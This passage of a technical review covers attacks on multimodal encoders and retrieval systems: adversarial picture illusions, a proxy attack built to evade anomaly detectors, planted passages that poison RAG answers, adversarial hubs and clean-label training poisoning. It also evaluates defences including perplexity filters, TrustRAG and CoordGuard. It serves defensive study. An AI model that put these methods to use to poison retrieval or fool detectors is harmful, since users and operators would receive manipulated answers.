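JPEG compression discards the fine detail that illusions rely on. When Tingwei Zhang and colleagues compressed the altered pictures before embedding them, the success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When they built an approximation of the compression into the search, the success rates were 88% and 94%. The resulting pictures matched their targets less closely, but their average cosine similarity of 0.40 on ImageBind was still higher than the 0.29 for true matches.

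The JPEG-resistant pictures also did better against the consistency check, which compares a picture's embedding with those of flipped, blurred or recompressed copies. The researchers conclude that their attack defeats this check because the values for adversarial and clean pictures overlap. Their figures support this better for ImageBind than for AudioCLIP. On AudioCLIP, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its mirror image was 0.97 for clean pictures (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.71 for JPEG-resistant illusions (standard deviation 0.07). If both sets of values roughly follow bell curves, a detector that only mirrored each picture would separate nearly all the attacks from the clean pictures. On ImageBind the averages were closer, at 0.97 and 0.87, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07. An attacker who expected the mirror test could also build mirroring into the search,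 so even the AudioCLIP result is a best case for the detector.

### How four anomaly detectors score an embedding

An operator can also ignore the picture and check whether its embedding lies among normal ones. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues tried four standard anomaly detectors, all of which compare an embedding with a set of reference embeddings. For example, if the reference embeddings are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), a suspicious one at (2, 3) is 3 units from its nearest reference, while neighbouring references are 1 unit apart.

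The k-nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new embedding to every reference embedding and takes the k-th smallest as the score. With k = 1, the suspicious point scores 3, while each reference point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour.

Local outlier factor (LOF) accounts for some normal regions being sparser than others. It finds the k nearest neighbours of the new embedding, averages the distances to them and takes the inverse as a measure of local density. (Each distance counts as at least the neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, which makes the result more stable.) It then computes the density around each neighbour in the same way and divides the average of these densities by the density around the new embedding. In the example, with k = 1, the density is 1/3 around the suspicious point and 1 around its neighbour, so the suspicious point scores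 3, while normal points score about 1.

An isolation forest pools the new embedding with the reference ones. It picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value of that coordinate and keeps the side that contains the embedding being scored. It repeats this until that embedding is alone. It runs the whole procedure many times and averages the number of cuts needed. A low average is suspicious. One cut on the second coordinate isolates the point at (2, 3), because all the others have the value 0 there, while the point at (2, 0) needs at least three cuts.

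Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the reference embeddings vary most. The score is the squared length of the part of the new embedding that lies outside those directions. Here the reference points vary only horizontally and the suspicious point is 3 units above them, so it scores 9.

An embedding at (2.5, 0) would pass all four tests, whatever picture produced it. The proxy attack tries to reach positions like this.

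### The proxy attack against these detectors

The illusion's objective contains one target and no reference to normal pictures. A picture tuned to "A photo of an elephant" may rank first for that search and drop sharply for "A walking elephant". The proxy attack of Zhifang Zhang and colleagues minimises a sum of two terms:

average of [1 − cos(picture, phrasing)] + α × average distance to normal pictures

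The "proxies" are 10 to 50 likely phrasings for the first average and 20 to 25 normal pictures of the target concept for the second. The constant α sets how much weight the attack gives to looking normal rather than reaching the target. The attack changed each colour value by at most 8/255, and the researchers tested the finished pictures on phrasings they had kept out of the attack.

They tested how suspicious the attacks looked by making some for LanguageBind, an encoder similar to ImageBind, and ranking each one by anomaly score using 100 reference points. A rank of about 1% is the most anomalous, and a normal picture would average about 50%. The table gives the average ranks in per cent.

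| Task | Attack | k-nearest-neighbour | LOF | Isolation forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Illusion | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Classification | Proxy | 35.64 | 21.78 | 71.29 | 28.71 |
| Retrieval | Illusion | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Retrieval | Proxy | 9.30 | 8.71 | 3.07 | 6.18 |

An operator who reviewed only the 5% of pictures ranked most suspicious by any one of the four detectors would see almost every illusion. In classification, the average proxy picture ranks so far outside that 5% that the operator would have to review a large share of all pictures to catch it. The isolation forest rates proxy pictures as more normal than most normal pictures.

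Hiding was harder in retrieval, where people phrase their searches in more varied ways. The researchers also gave hiding less weight there by using an α of 0.4 instead of 1.0. The isolation forest's average rank, 3.07%, is inside the 5% budget, while the other three averages are outside it. An average rank only sets limits on the detection rate. Since no picture can rank much below 1%, an average of 3.07% means that at least three quarters of the attacks must be in the top 10%. Reviewing that many pictures would catch most of the attacks, but it would mean opening about 100,000 pictures in a catalogue of a million. The isolation forest was the least useful detector in classification and the most useful in retrieval, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on the other.

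The researchers then measured how often an attack both passed the detector and achieved its aim, averaging over two datasets and three encoders (ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE). In classification, detection cut the success rate of illusions from 93% to 20%, but it cut the proxy attack's rate only from 98% to 84%. In retrieval, the rate fell from 46% to 15% for illusions and from 78% to 62% for the proxy attack.

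The averages combine very different results from different encoders. On one classification dataset, 66% of illusions still succeeded on One-PEACE with detection switched on, compared with 18% on each of the other two encoders. The researchers attribute this to One-PEACE spreading its picture embeddings more widely, so an unusual one stands out less. The same spread makes it harder for an attack to match many phrasings at once. Without detection, the proxy attack on retrieval from MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, succeeded 31% of the time on One-PEACE, compared with 71% on ImageBind and 87% on LanguageBind.

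A small number of such pictures can also degrade a whole search system. When proxy pictures made up 1% of the MSCOCO collection, the share of searches whose top result was the right picture fell from 41% to 20% on ImageBind and from 40% to 12% on LanguageBind. On One-PEACE it fell only from 37% to 33%.

The proxy attack also works on sound. In audio classification, detection reduced its success rate from 100% to 91%, and that of illusions from 100% to 21%. On text, where the researchers allowed changes to at most 10% of the word fragments, the proxy attack's success rate in classification was only 37% before detection and 26% after.

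These tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the proxy attack is designed to evade distance-based detectors but the operator does not adapt the detectors in response. None of the four detectors uses a measure such as Mahalanobis distance, which compares the deviation in each direction with the normal variation in that direction and might have exposed more of the attacks. The researchers did weaken the attack easily by testing with 80 varied phrasings of each category instead of one standard phrasing. This lowered the success rate from nearly 100% to 81% for attacks tuned to the standard phrasing and limited to changes of 4/255.

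### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Some newer defences try to remove an attack without detecting it first. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) pass each picture through a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it with some random variation. They make ten rebuilt versions, run the rest of the system on each and take a majority vote. On ImageBind, with an image generator as the next stage, the success rate of illusions fell from 62% to 0%.

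Plain JPEG compression also reduced it to 0% in the same comparison, but rebuilding recovered the original label more often, for 43% of attacked pictures compared with 25% under JPEG. Without any attack or defence, the generator produced the right label 42% of the time, so the recovery was about as good as it could be. Rebuilding doesn't reveal to the operator that an attack took place.

Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the autoencoder and included it in the search. After 3,000 steps, most attacks had a cosine similarity to the target below 0.19, compared with an average of 0.52 for successful attacks on the undefended system. This is encouraging, but the researchers attribute the result partly to the autoencoder disrupting the gradient that guides the attacker's search. This disruption can make a search fail even when a successful alteration exists.

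A stronger test replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation and averages over many random runs. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues tested DiffPure this way. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. The proxy attack succeeded 68% of the time in classification and 72% in retrieval, compared with about 10% for illusions. They used a different encoder and rebuilding model, so the autoencoder defence might do better, but nobody has yet run a comparable test on it.

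Other work uses CLIP itself as a detector. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) measure how similar each picture is to ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They find the direction in which these ten similarities vary most across 200 clean pictures, then score a new picture by its position along that direction. The detector was tested on attacks against four ordinary image classifiers and doesn't need details of the classifiers.

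The average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, depending on the classifier, but it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 on the two hardest attacks. Krakover and colleagues found that these attacks concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, whereas CLIP responds more to changes that resemble random noise. The wording of the phrases also matters a lot. "A noisy image" was useless, and the researchers picked the final ten by their performance on a validation set. They report no test against an attacker who knows the phrases and could add the ten similarities to the attack's objective.

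Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a larger set of general phrases and look at the whole pattern of similarities. Their detector measures, among other things, whether related phrases get similar scores, how far the pattern departs from that of clean pictures, and how much it shifts when the picture changes slightly. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked pictures turns these measurements into a score. In tests on three CLIP-style encoders, the detector did better than detectors based on distances between embeddings, and it still worked fairly well on kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The evaluation also includes attackers who know the detector. The attacks tested aim only to make the classifier wrong, which is easier than steering a picture to a chosen sentence and may leave different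 traces.

If a detector is built on a public encoder, attackers can practise on their own copy of that encoder. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines this for detectors of AI-generated images built on the public encoders CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. An attack that used knowledge of the encoder, without full knowledge of the detector, did about as well as standard projected gradient descent. The detector built on DINOv2 was the most resistant, but the success rate against it still reached 62%. The choice of encoder can therefore matter as much as the detection method, and keeping the detector's final layers secret gives limited protection if the encoder is public.

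### Word swaps leave a trace

The results for text are more favourable to defenders. In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) attacked text classifiers by replacing the most influential words with synonyms. They then trained a linear classifier with only 769 parameters to distinguish the sentence embeddings of attacked texts from those of the originals.

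They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are attacks with the share of attacks flagged. With equal numbers of attacked and original texts, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, and a perfect one scores 1. In the table, the fooling rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack caused the system to misclassify.

| Task | Words replaced | Fooling rate | Detector's F1 | Fooling rate when avoiding the detector |
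|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25 | 70% | 0.91 | 19% |
| Emotions in tweets | 6 | 77% | 0.84 | 23% |
| News topics | 40 | 65% | 0.95 | 16% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 25 | 52% | 0.80 | 14% |

In a fifth task, the attackers added three words to the end of each transcript of a spoken English test, which raised the automatic scores by an average of 0.51 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The detector's F1 was 0.99, and attackers who avoided it gained 0.23 points. On the encyclopedia task, a method based on the model's uncertainty outperformed the linear classifier, with an F1 of 0.90. A detector that measured how improbable the wording was had an F1 between 0.67 and 0.69 throughout, hardly better than flagging everything.

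Attackers who knew the detector kept only about a quarter to a third of their fooling rate on the four classification tasks. They used a simple method, rejecting any replacement that triggered an alarm. A search that balanced fooling the classifier against avoiding detection might do better, as it did for images. The detector was also trained on thousands of examples of the same attack, although Raina and Gales found that a detector trained on replaced words still scored 0.81 on added words. They tested BERT and ELECTRA, which are small encoders by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

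Raina and Gales base their explanation on principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them. A well-trained encoder puts the information that the classifier needs into the first few directions. An attack has to shift the embedding along those directions to change the answer, but it also disturbs directions that the classifier hardly uses. Raina and Gales call this disturbance the residue. For tweets, they kept only five directions at a time and retrained the detector on each group. The first few directions were best for identifying the emotion, and the next few were best for identifying attacks.

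The method failed on ordinary pictures. When each pixel value could change by up to 12 out of 255, the F1 was 0.68, about the same as flagging every input. Raina and Gales suspected that the form of the input explained the difference. In a picture, an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values slightly, so that the effects add up in the direction that matters for the attack and stay small in other directions. In text, an attacker using synonyms has to replace a whole word and accept any side effects of the new one.

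Two experiments tested how the size of the changes affects detection. The first attacked the tweet classifier by making tiny adjustments directly to the word vectors, which a real attacker couldn't do by typing. This fooled the classifier about as often as swapping words, but the detector's F1 dropped to 0.67. The second reduced pictures to four possible levels per pixel value, so that any change had to be a large jump. The detector's F1 rose to 0.78 when the attack changed 200 values and to 0.84 when it changed 400.

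The size of the change may matter more than its form. The word swaps changed the tweet classifier's input vectors about nine times as much as the fine adjustments did. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, because none compares jumps and fine adjustments of equal size. Larger changes to ordinary pictures were easier to catch with a different detector, one based on Mahalanobis distance. Its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.87 when the limit on changes rose from 12 to 48 out of 255.

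## Experiments with documents planted in a search collection

An attacker who plants a new document, unlike one who swaps words in an existing text, has no original to preserve. In experiments, a handful of documents planted among thousands or millions of others reached the top results for many searches. Filters for garbled text catch the early versions of this attack but miss fluent ones. Other defences discard retrieved passages that agree suspiciously with each other, but legitimate sources also agree, so some correct evidence is lost too.

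### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

A planted passage must meet two conditions to change a RAG system's answer. The search must return the passage among the top results for the target question, and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict. For example, a copy of the question is as close to it as a text can be, but contains no false answer for the model to repeat.

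Earlier work by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, dealt mainly with the retrieval condition. They sorted sample queries into groups of similar ones and made one passage of 50 word fragments for each group, choosing the fragments to maximise

average over the group of E(q) · E(a)

where E(q) is the embedding of a query and E(a) that of the planted passage. They added the results to 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia and ran new queries from Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question-answering dataset. The table gives the percentage of queries for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20.

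| Encoder | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, further trained for search | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 planted passages, at least one reached the top 20 results for at least 50% of queries on every encoder. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8,841,823 web passages, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 75% of queries on Contriever. On ANCE and the two DPR encoders, planting 50 passages put at least one in the top 20 for only 12% to 16% of queries. Contriever is unusually easy to attack, so studies that rely on it can exaggerate the danger to other systems.

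The planted passages worked well on other topics but rarely on other encoders. Fifty passages made from NQ questions succeeded on 94% of questions about finance, but passages made for one encoder succeeded on a different one in fewer than 0.5% of searches. They never worked against BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by shared keywords. An operator who runs both kinds of search could treat a passage as suspicious if it ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword results, although a legitimate paraphrase can show the same pattern.

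Zou and colleagues gave each planted text two parts, one to resemble the target question and one to state a false answer convincingly. In each collection, they targeted 100 questions, ten at a time, and planted five texts for each. The system retrieved five passages per question. The table compares their attack with simpler ones on NQ.

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
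|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Passages made by the method of Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The attacker needed no access to the encoder for these results. The success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose collection has 5,233,329 texts, and 91% on MS MARCO. Against a chatbot built on 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, it was between 94% and 100%. These figures are for PaLM 2, a model from 2023, and GPT-4 gave similar results on the first three collections. On HotpotQA, the false account alone succeeded every time, so adding the part aimed at the encoder did not help the attacker there.

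The set-up favours the attacker in two ways. The attacker knows the question in advance, although rewording it with a language model only lowered the success rate to 79–93%. The attacker also supplies as many texts as the system retrieves, so planted text can fill the whole prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. Other retrieved passages don't hinder the attack if they don't contain the answer. This may be why the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA when the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them planted.

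Wrong answers alone are unlikely to alert an operator, because the system got between 17% and 30% of the questions wrong before any attack. Zou and colleagues consider it too time-consuming to read the retrieved texts after every error, since errors can have many other causes.

### Covering a whole topic

Someone who wants to smear a public figure can't know exactly what users will ask. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested this harder case. Its attack, GASLITE, combines a fixed, readable message with a string of words that moves the document's embedding towards the average of sample queries. The attack requires the encoder's weights, which are public for many popular encoders.

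Researchers planted ten passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO and tried new queries about eight concepts, one of them Harry Potter. On six of nine encoders, a planted passage appeared in the top ten for more than half of the queries, averaged over the concepts. When the attacker knew the exact query, a single planted passage ranked first every time on all nine encoders. When the queries could be about anything, 100 planted passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders. A single vector can't be close to queries that are far apart, so broader targets need more planted passages.

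The same ten Harry Potter passages also worked without adjustment in OpenWebUI, a popular chat application. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid them in the text of the first Harry Potter novel and asked 20 questions about Harry. The search returned planted text for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. With only 20 questions, the true rate of changed answers could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. When they planted the message without the optimised string, it appeared for only 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The application's interface didn't show the retrieved text, so users would see a negative answer but not the strange passage that caused it.

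Some encoders were much easier to attack than others. Those that crowd their embeddings into a narrow region tended to be more vulnerable, probably because one planted vector can then be close to many queries. Newer encoders built on large language models are also vulnerable. The attack on a single known query worked every time on three more recent encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that success in reaching the top 20 still varies substantially with the encoder, the dataset and the number of planted documents.

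Some systems rank passages by the dot product of the query and passage vectors instead of the cosine, so an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Zhong and colleagues therefore capped the length of every stored vector. On Contriever, this cut the success rate of 50 planted passages from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary search accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. They didn't adapt their attack to the cap, but Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted theirs, GASLITE, to a similar defence that filters out unusually long vectors, and it reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries. Checking vector length is therefore still worthwhile in systems that use the dot product. It offers no protection in systems that use the cosine, which ignores length, and GASLITE also worked against those.

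### Hubs made on purpose

An attacker can adjust pictures more finely than words. Tingwei Zhang, Suya and colleagues used this control in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) to create artificial hubs, which are embeddings close to many others. They changed each colour value of a picture by at most 16/255 to move its embedding towards the average of 100 sample captions. They added the picture to a gallery of 5,000 photographs and ran 25,000 caption searches on ImageBind. The altered picture came first in about 21,000 searches, while the strongest natural hub came first in 102.

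On average, a caption was closer to the altered picture than to its own photograph, with cosine similarities of 0.39 and 0.31. But the gallery was small, and a larger one would contain more images that closely match each caption. In tests on text, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and found that the attack succeeded less often overall as the collection grew.

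The attack was weaker when users searched with pictures instead of captions. In a gallery of 200 bird photographs, the hub came first in 5.5% of searches on ImageBind, though it was in the top ten in 88%. The attackers also tested a demonstration system from the database company Pinecone without having its exact encoder. A hub came first in 7.5% of searches there and in the top five in 32%.

Querybank normalisation, a defence designed for natural hubs, compares every stored item with a bank of typical queries. If an item scores highly for many of them, the system lowers its score in real searches. This reduced the proportion of searches that ranked the hub first from 85% to zero. The full method requires a lot of computation because the operator has to repeat the comparison whenever the stored items change. With a version that requires less computation, the hub still made the top ten in 45%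 of searches.

The defence failed against hubs aimed at one topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped captions by meaning and made a hub for each group. These hubs came first for every caption in their group without the defence and for 95.3% with it. They came first for only 0.1% of captions in general, so counting each item's appearances would hardly expose them. A bank with many queries on every topic might catch them, but it would take more resources to build and run.

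### Perplexity filters and fluent text

The usual first defence for text is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to word fragment i after the ones before it, the perplexity of n fragments is

exp[ −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ ]

If every fragment had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random strings of words score far higher than ordinary prose.

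Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the perplexity filter separated the gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues almost perfectly from Wikipedia passages. The filter also caught the original GASLITE passages. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized the attack for low perplexity as well, it kept most of its success despite the filter. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any normal passage, so that it raised no false alarms. A stricter threshold might have caught more planted passages but would also have removed some genuine ones.

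PoisonedRAG does not need to optimise its text for the encoder, because a language model writes the false account and the rest can be an ordinary question. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of their texts would also flag a large share of clean ones. Later attacks produced fluent text that was also optimised for the encoder. The documents in *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) passed perplexity and simple readability filters but transferred poorly between encoders, which the paper suggests as a possible basis for a defence. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), a perplexity filter easily caught passages built by older word-by-word methods but did poorly at distinguishing the new ones from genuine top results.

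*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports how well a perplexity filter detects attacks that degrade answers without making the system refuse. The filter's AUC was 0.548 on NQ, close to guessing, and 0.760 on HotpotQA. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, it was only 0.197 because the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1. An operator could reverse the filter on FiQA to flag text that is too fluent, which would raise the AUC to about 0.80. But the reversed filter would penalise well-written genuine passages, and its AUC on HotpotQA would be only 0.24. To choose between the two filters, the operator would have to know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

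*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) likewise found that attackers can easily get malicious text past a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is, so it becomes less useful for telling planted text from genuine text as language models write more of both.

### Comparing the retrieved passages with each other

Several planted passages may stand out together even if each looks normal by itself. *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres and recalculates the centres until they stop changing. It treats a very dense group as suspicious, then compares the remaining passages with the language model's internal knowledge. To avoid deleting good evidence, it leaves a group alone if a malicious passage is paired with a clean one, so a lone planted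 passage can survive this stage. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the documents before the final retrieval and removes those packed too tightly around a cluster's centre.

Other defences use the claims made in the passages. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) identifies contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set without any. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked sources.

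Both methods have mathematical guarantees that hold only if enough honest passages give consistent answers. They use agreement as a sign of reliability, so they can fail when an attacker supplies most of the agreeing passages. If three of five passages name the same wrong person and the other two are correct, a simple vote picks the wrong person.

*RevPRAG* (2024) tries to recognise poisoned answers from the language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. This method doesn't depend on the fluency or number of the passages, but the operator must be able to read the activations, and a company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't.

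### How CoordGuard scores a group of passages

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, The Web Conference 2027) proposes CoordGuard, a defence against attackers who plant several passages that support the same false answer in different words. Such passages must be close to the question for the search to return them, and they tend to be close to each other because they make the same claim. They are therefore inliers, whereas the outlier detectors that researchers tried on altered pictures are designed to find points far from the others. In the tests, a detector of isolated embeddings removed all the planted passages in 17% of attacks, compared with 73% for CoordGuard.

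CoordGuard works on the few passages retrieved for one question, and the encoder it uses can differ from the one that ran the search. Let sᵢ be the cosine similarity between passage i and the question, and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between passages i and j. The method first gives each pair of passages a query-weighted affinity:

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Because the formula uses the smaller of the two query similarities, a pair scores highly only if both passages are close to the question.

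Affinities run higher for some questions than for others, so CoordGuard rescales them:

Zᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ − median of W) / (MAD of W + ε)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the affinities from their median, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A few extreme pairs hardly affect the median or the MAD, so statisticians call this kind of normalisation robust. CoordGuard links every pair with a Z above 1.

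Five passages make ten pairs. Suppose the three pairs among passages A, B and C each have an affinity of 0.765, and the other seven have affinities from 0.55 to 0.61 in steps of 0.01. The median is 0.595 and the MAD is 0.03. The three high pairs each have a Z of about 5.7, and the next highest has a Z of 0.5. CoordGuard therefore links A, B and C but not the other two passages.

Passages joined by links, directly or through others, form a component. Each component C with at least two passages gets the score

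Φ(C) = D × R × ln(1 + |C|)

where D is the average similarity between its passages, R is their average similarity to the question, and |C| is the number of passages. Three passages with a mutual similarity of 0.90 and a query similarity of 0.85 score 0.90 × 0.85 × ln 4 = 1.06. A pair with higher similarities, 0.92 and 0.88, scores 0.92 × 0.88 × ln 3 = 0.89. The larger group scores higher because it can do more to sway the answer. The component with the highest score is the one that CoordGuard may remove.

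The score doesn't depend on whether the passages are true. Suppose a user asks who won a football final and the search returns three accurate match reports. Because they describe the same match and name the same winner, they could easily have a mutual similarity of 0.90 and a query similarity of 0.85. Their score would then be 1.06, the same as for three planted reports that name the losing team. Li and colleagues call this overlap between accurate passages "benign co-relevance". Removing duplicates first wouldn't help much, because near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of the clean questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy. In 80% of those questions, the group it found contained the only passages that supported the answer.

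One of CoordGuard's two modes, always-filter, removes the top-scoring component whenever there is one. It removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, and on average it removed about half of the five passages. The rescaling helps explain these high rates. By definition, about half of all pairs lie at least one MAD from the median. If those pairs are evenly split above and below the median, about a quarter of all pairs exceed the threshold, even when the collection contains no planted text.

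In the second mode, a gate removes the component only if its score is unusually high. The operator runs questions on a collection believed to be clean and sets the threshold so that, for example, only the top 20% of scores exceed it. This requires no examples of attacks, but the operator must recalibrate after any change to the encoder, the collection or the number of passages retrieved. Any planted text in the collection used for calibration could also distort the threshold.

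### Blocked attacks and lost answers

Li and colleagues used 1,000 NQ questions with four random seeds, three planted passages per question and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of targeted cases, and all three did in 52.9%, making up a majority of the top five. For these tests, the researchers added the planted passages to a shortlist of 50 that a keyword search had already drawn from the clean collection. When they put the planted passages in the full collection instead, the rates fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

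The table shows the results for the shortlist version. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when the collection contains no planted passages. Attack success is the share of answers that contain the attacker's claim, counting only cases where at least one planted passage reached the top five.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.576 |
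| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 0.216 | 0.512 |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| CoordGuard, gate | 0.315 | 0.331 |
| CoordGuard, always-filter | 0.192 | 0.167 |

The always-filter mode blocks the most attacks, but with it the system loses about two in five of its correct answers on clean questions. Accuracy under attack rose only from 0.158 to 0.200, and most of the answers the attack would have controlled became wrong in some other way. The gate keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy but lets through a third of the attacks. BiRD, another recent defence that Li and colleagues reproduced, came close to the always-filter mode, with an attack success of 0.182 and a clean accuracy of 0.222.

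The loss of clean accuracy depends on the collection. On HotpotQA, always filtering cut clean accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and attack success from 0.735 to 0.309. Attack success also depends on which passages are deleted. On NQ questions where CoordGuard found a component, deleting the same number of passages at random left attack success at 0.469, compared with 0.138 for CoordGuard.

The score is mediocre at telling attacked questions from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.657 to 0.740 across seven encoders. At one setting, the gate acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If one question in a thousand were under attack, it would act on nearly 200 clean questions for every attacked one. That may be tolerable for an automatic filter, since clean accuracy at this setting was still 0.308, but it would overwhelm anyone reviewing the flagged questions by hand.

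The guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG hold under their own conditions, so the weak results here don't contradict them. The attack success rate against both methods was 0.228 with one planted passage in the top five, 0.519 with two, and 0.591 with three. Two planted passages can be the largest group that agrees if the genuine passages are vague or inconsistent. The test also asked for short answers, which reduced both methods to picking the most common answer, so it didn't test everything ReliabilityRAG can do.

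The figure for SeCon-RAG has a similar problem. In a single-seed comparison, attack success was 0.407 with SeCon-RAG and 0.153 with CoordGuard. However, the filter in the version that Li and colleagues tested keeps the more self-consistent of two clusters, while the original paper describes a step that removes tight clusters, so the result may not represent the original method.

CoordGuard is weakest when there are very few or very many planted passages. In a controlled test, attack success was 0.213 with one planted passage in the top five, 0.067 with two and 0.081 with three. A lone planted passage has no others to link with. When the attacker planted five passages for five places, as in PoisonedRAG, attack success was 0.383.

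Some tests gave the attacker partial knowledge of the defence. Writing passages that resembled each other less raised attack success to 0.290. Choosing candidate passages with lower CoordGuard scores raised success from 0.180 to 0.219, and a version that also tested the candidates on the language model raised it from 0.166 to 0.225. Li and colleagues did not test end-to-end adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimises the text against the search, CoordGuard and the language model together. The largest language model they tried had 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the results carry over to the much larger models behind most commercial chatbots.

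## Experiments with poisoned training data and tampered encoders

An attacker who poisons training data or tampers with an encoder corrupts the search system before anyone uses it, whereas planted documents mislead a system whose encoder works as intended. In experiments, detectors that look for a separate group of poisoned items among the embeddings caught nearly all early attacks but few attacks designed to keep such a group from forming. Tests for tampered encoders have had similar results, and the buyer of an encoder can run only some of them.

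### Correct labels in the wrong place

Teams that build on a published encoder often leave it unchanged and train only a final layer that sorts its embeddings into categories. A single training picture can corrupt such a classifier, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a picture t that the finished classifier should get wrong, and a picture b from the category it should mistake t for. The attacker then searches for a picture x that minimises

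||f(x) − f(t)||² + β ||x − b||²

where f(x) is the embedding of x. The first term pulls that embedding towards the embedding of t. The second keeps the pixels close to those of b, and β sets how much this matters. The result is a feature collision, in which two pictures that look different have nearly the same embedding.

Suppose t shows a fish and b shows a dog. The poisoned picture looks like the dog, so anyone would label it "dog", but its embedding is close to the fish's. Training moves the boundary between the categories until the poisoned picture is on the dog side, and the nearby fish usually ends up there too. The attacker doesn't alter the picture of the fish, so a person who inspects it after the model misclassifies it will find nothing wrong.

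Shafahi and colleagues tried this with 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, using one poisoned picture among 1,801 training pictures. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, which an operator would hardly notice. The attack always worked partly because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and could fit every training picture exactly. It was much harder when the victim retrained the whole network, because the early layers adapted and moved the poisoned picture back among the others in its category. The researchers then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

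Checking labels does not reveal a feature collision, because the poisoned picture is labelled correctly. A reviewer who relabelled the training set from scratch would give it the same label.

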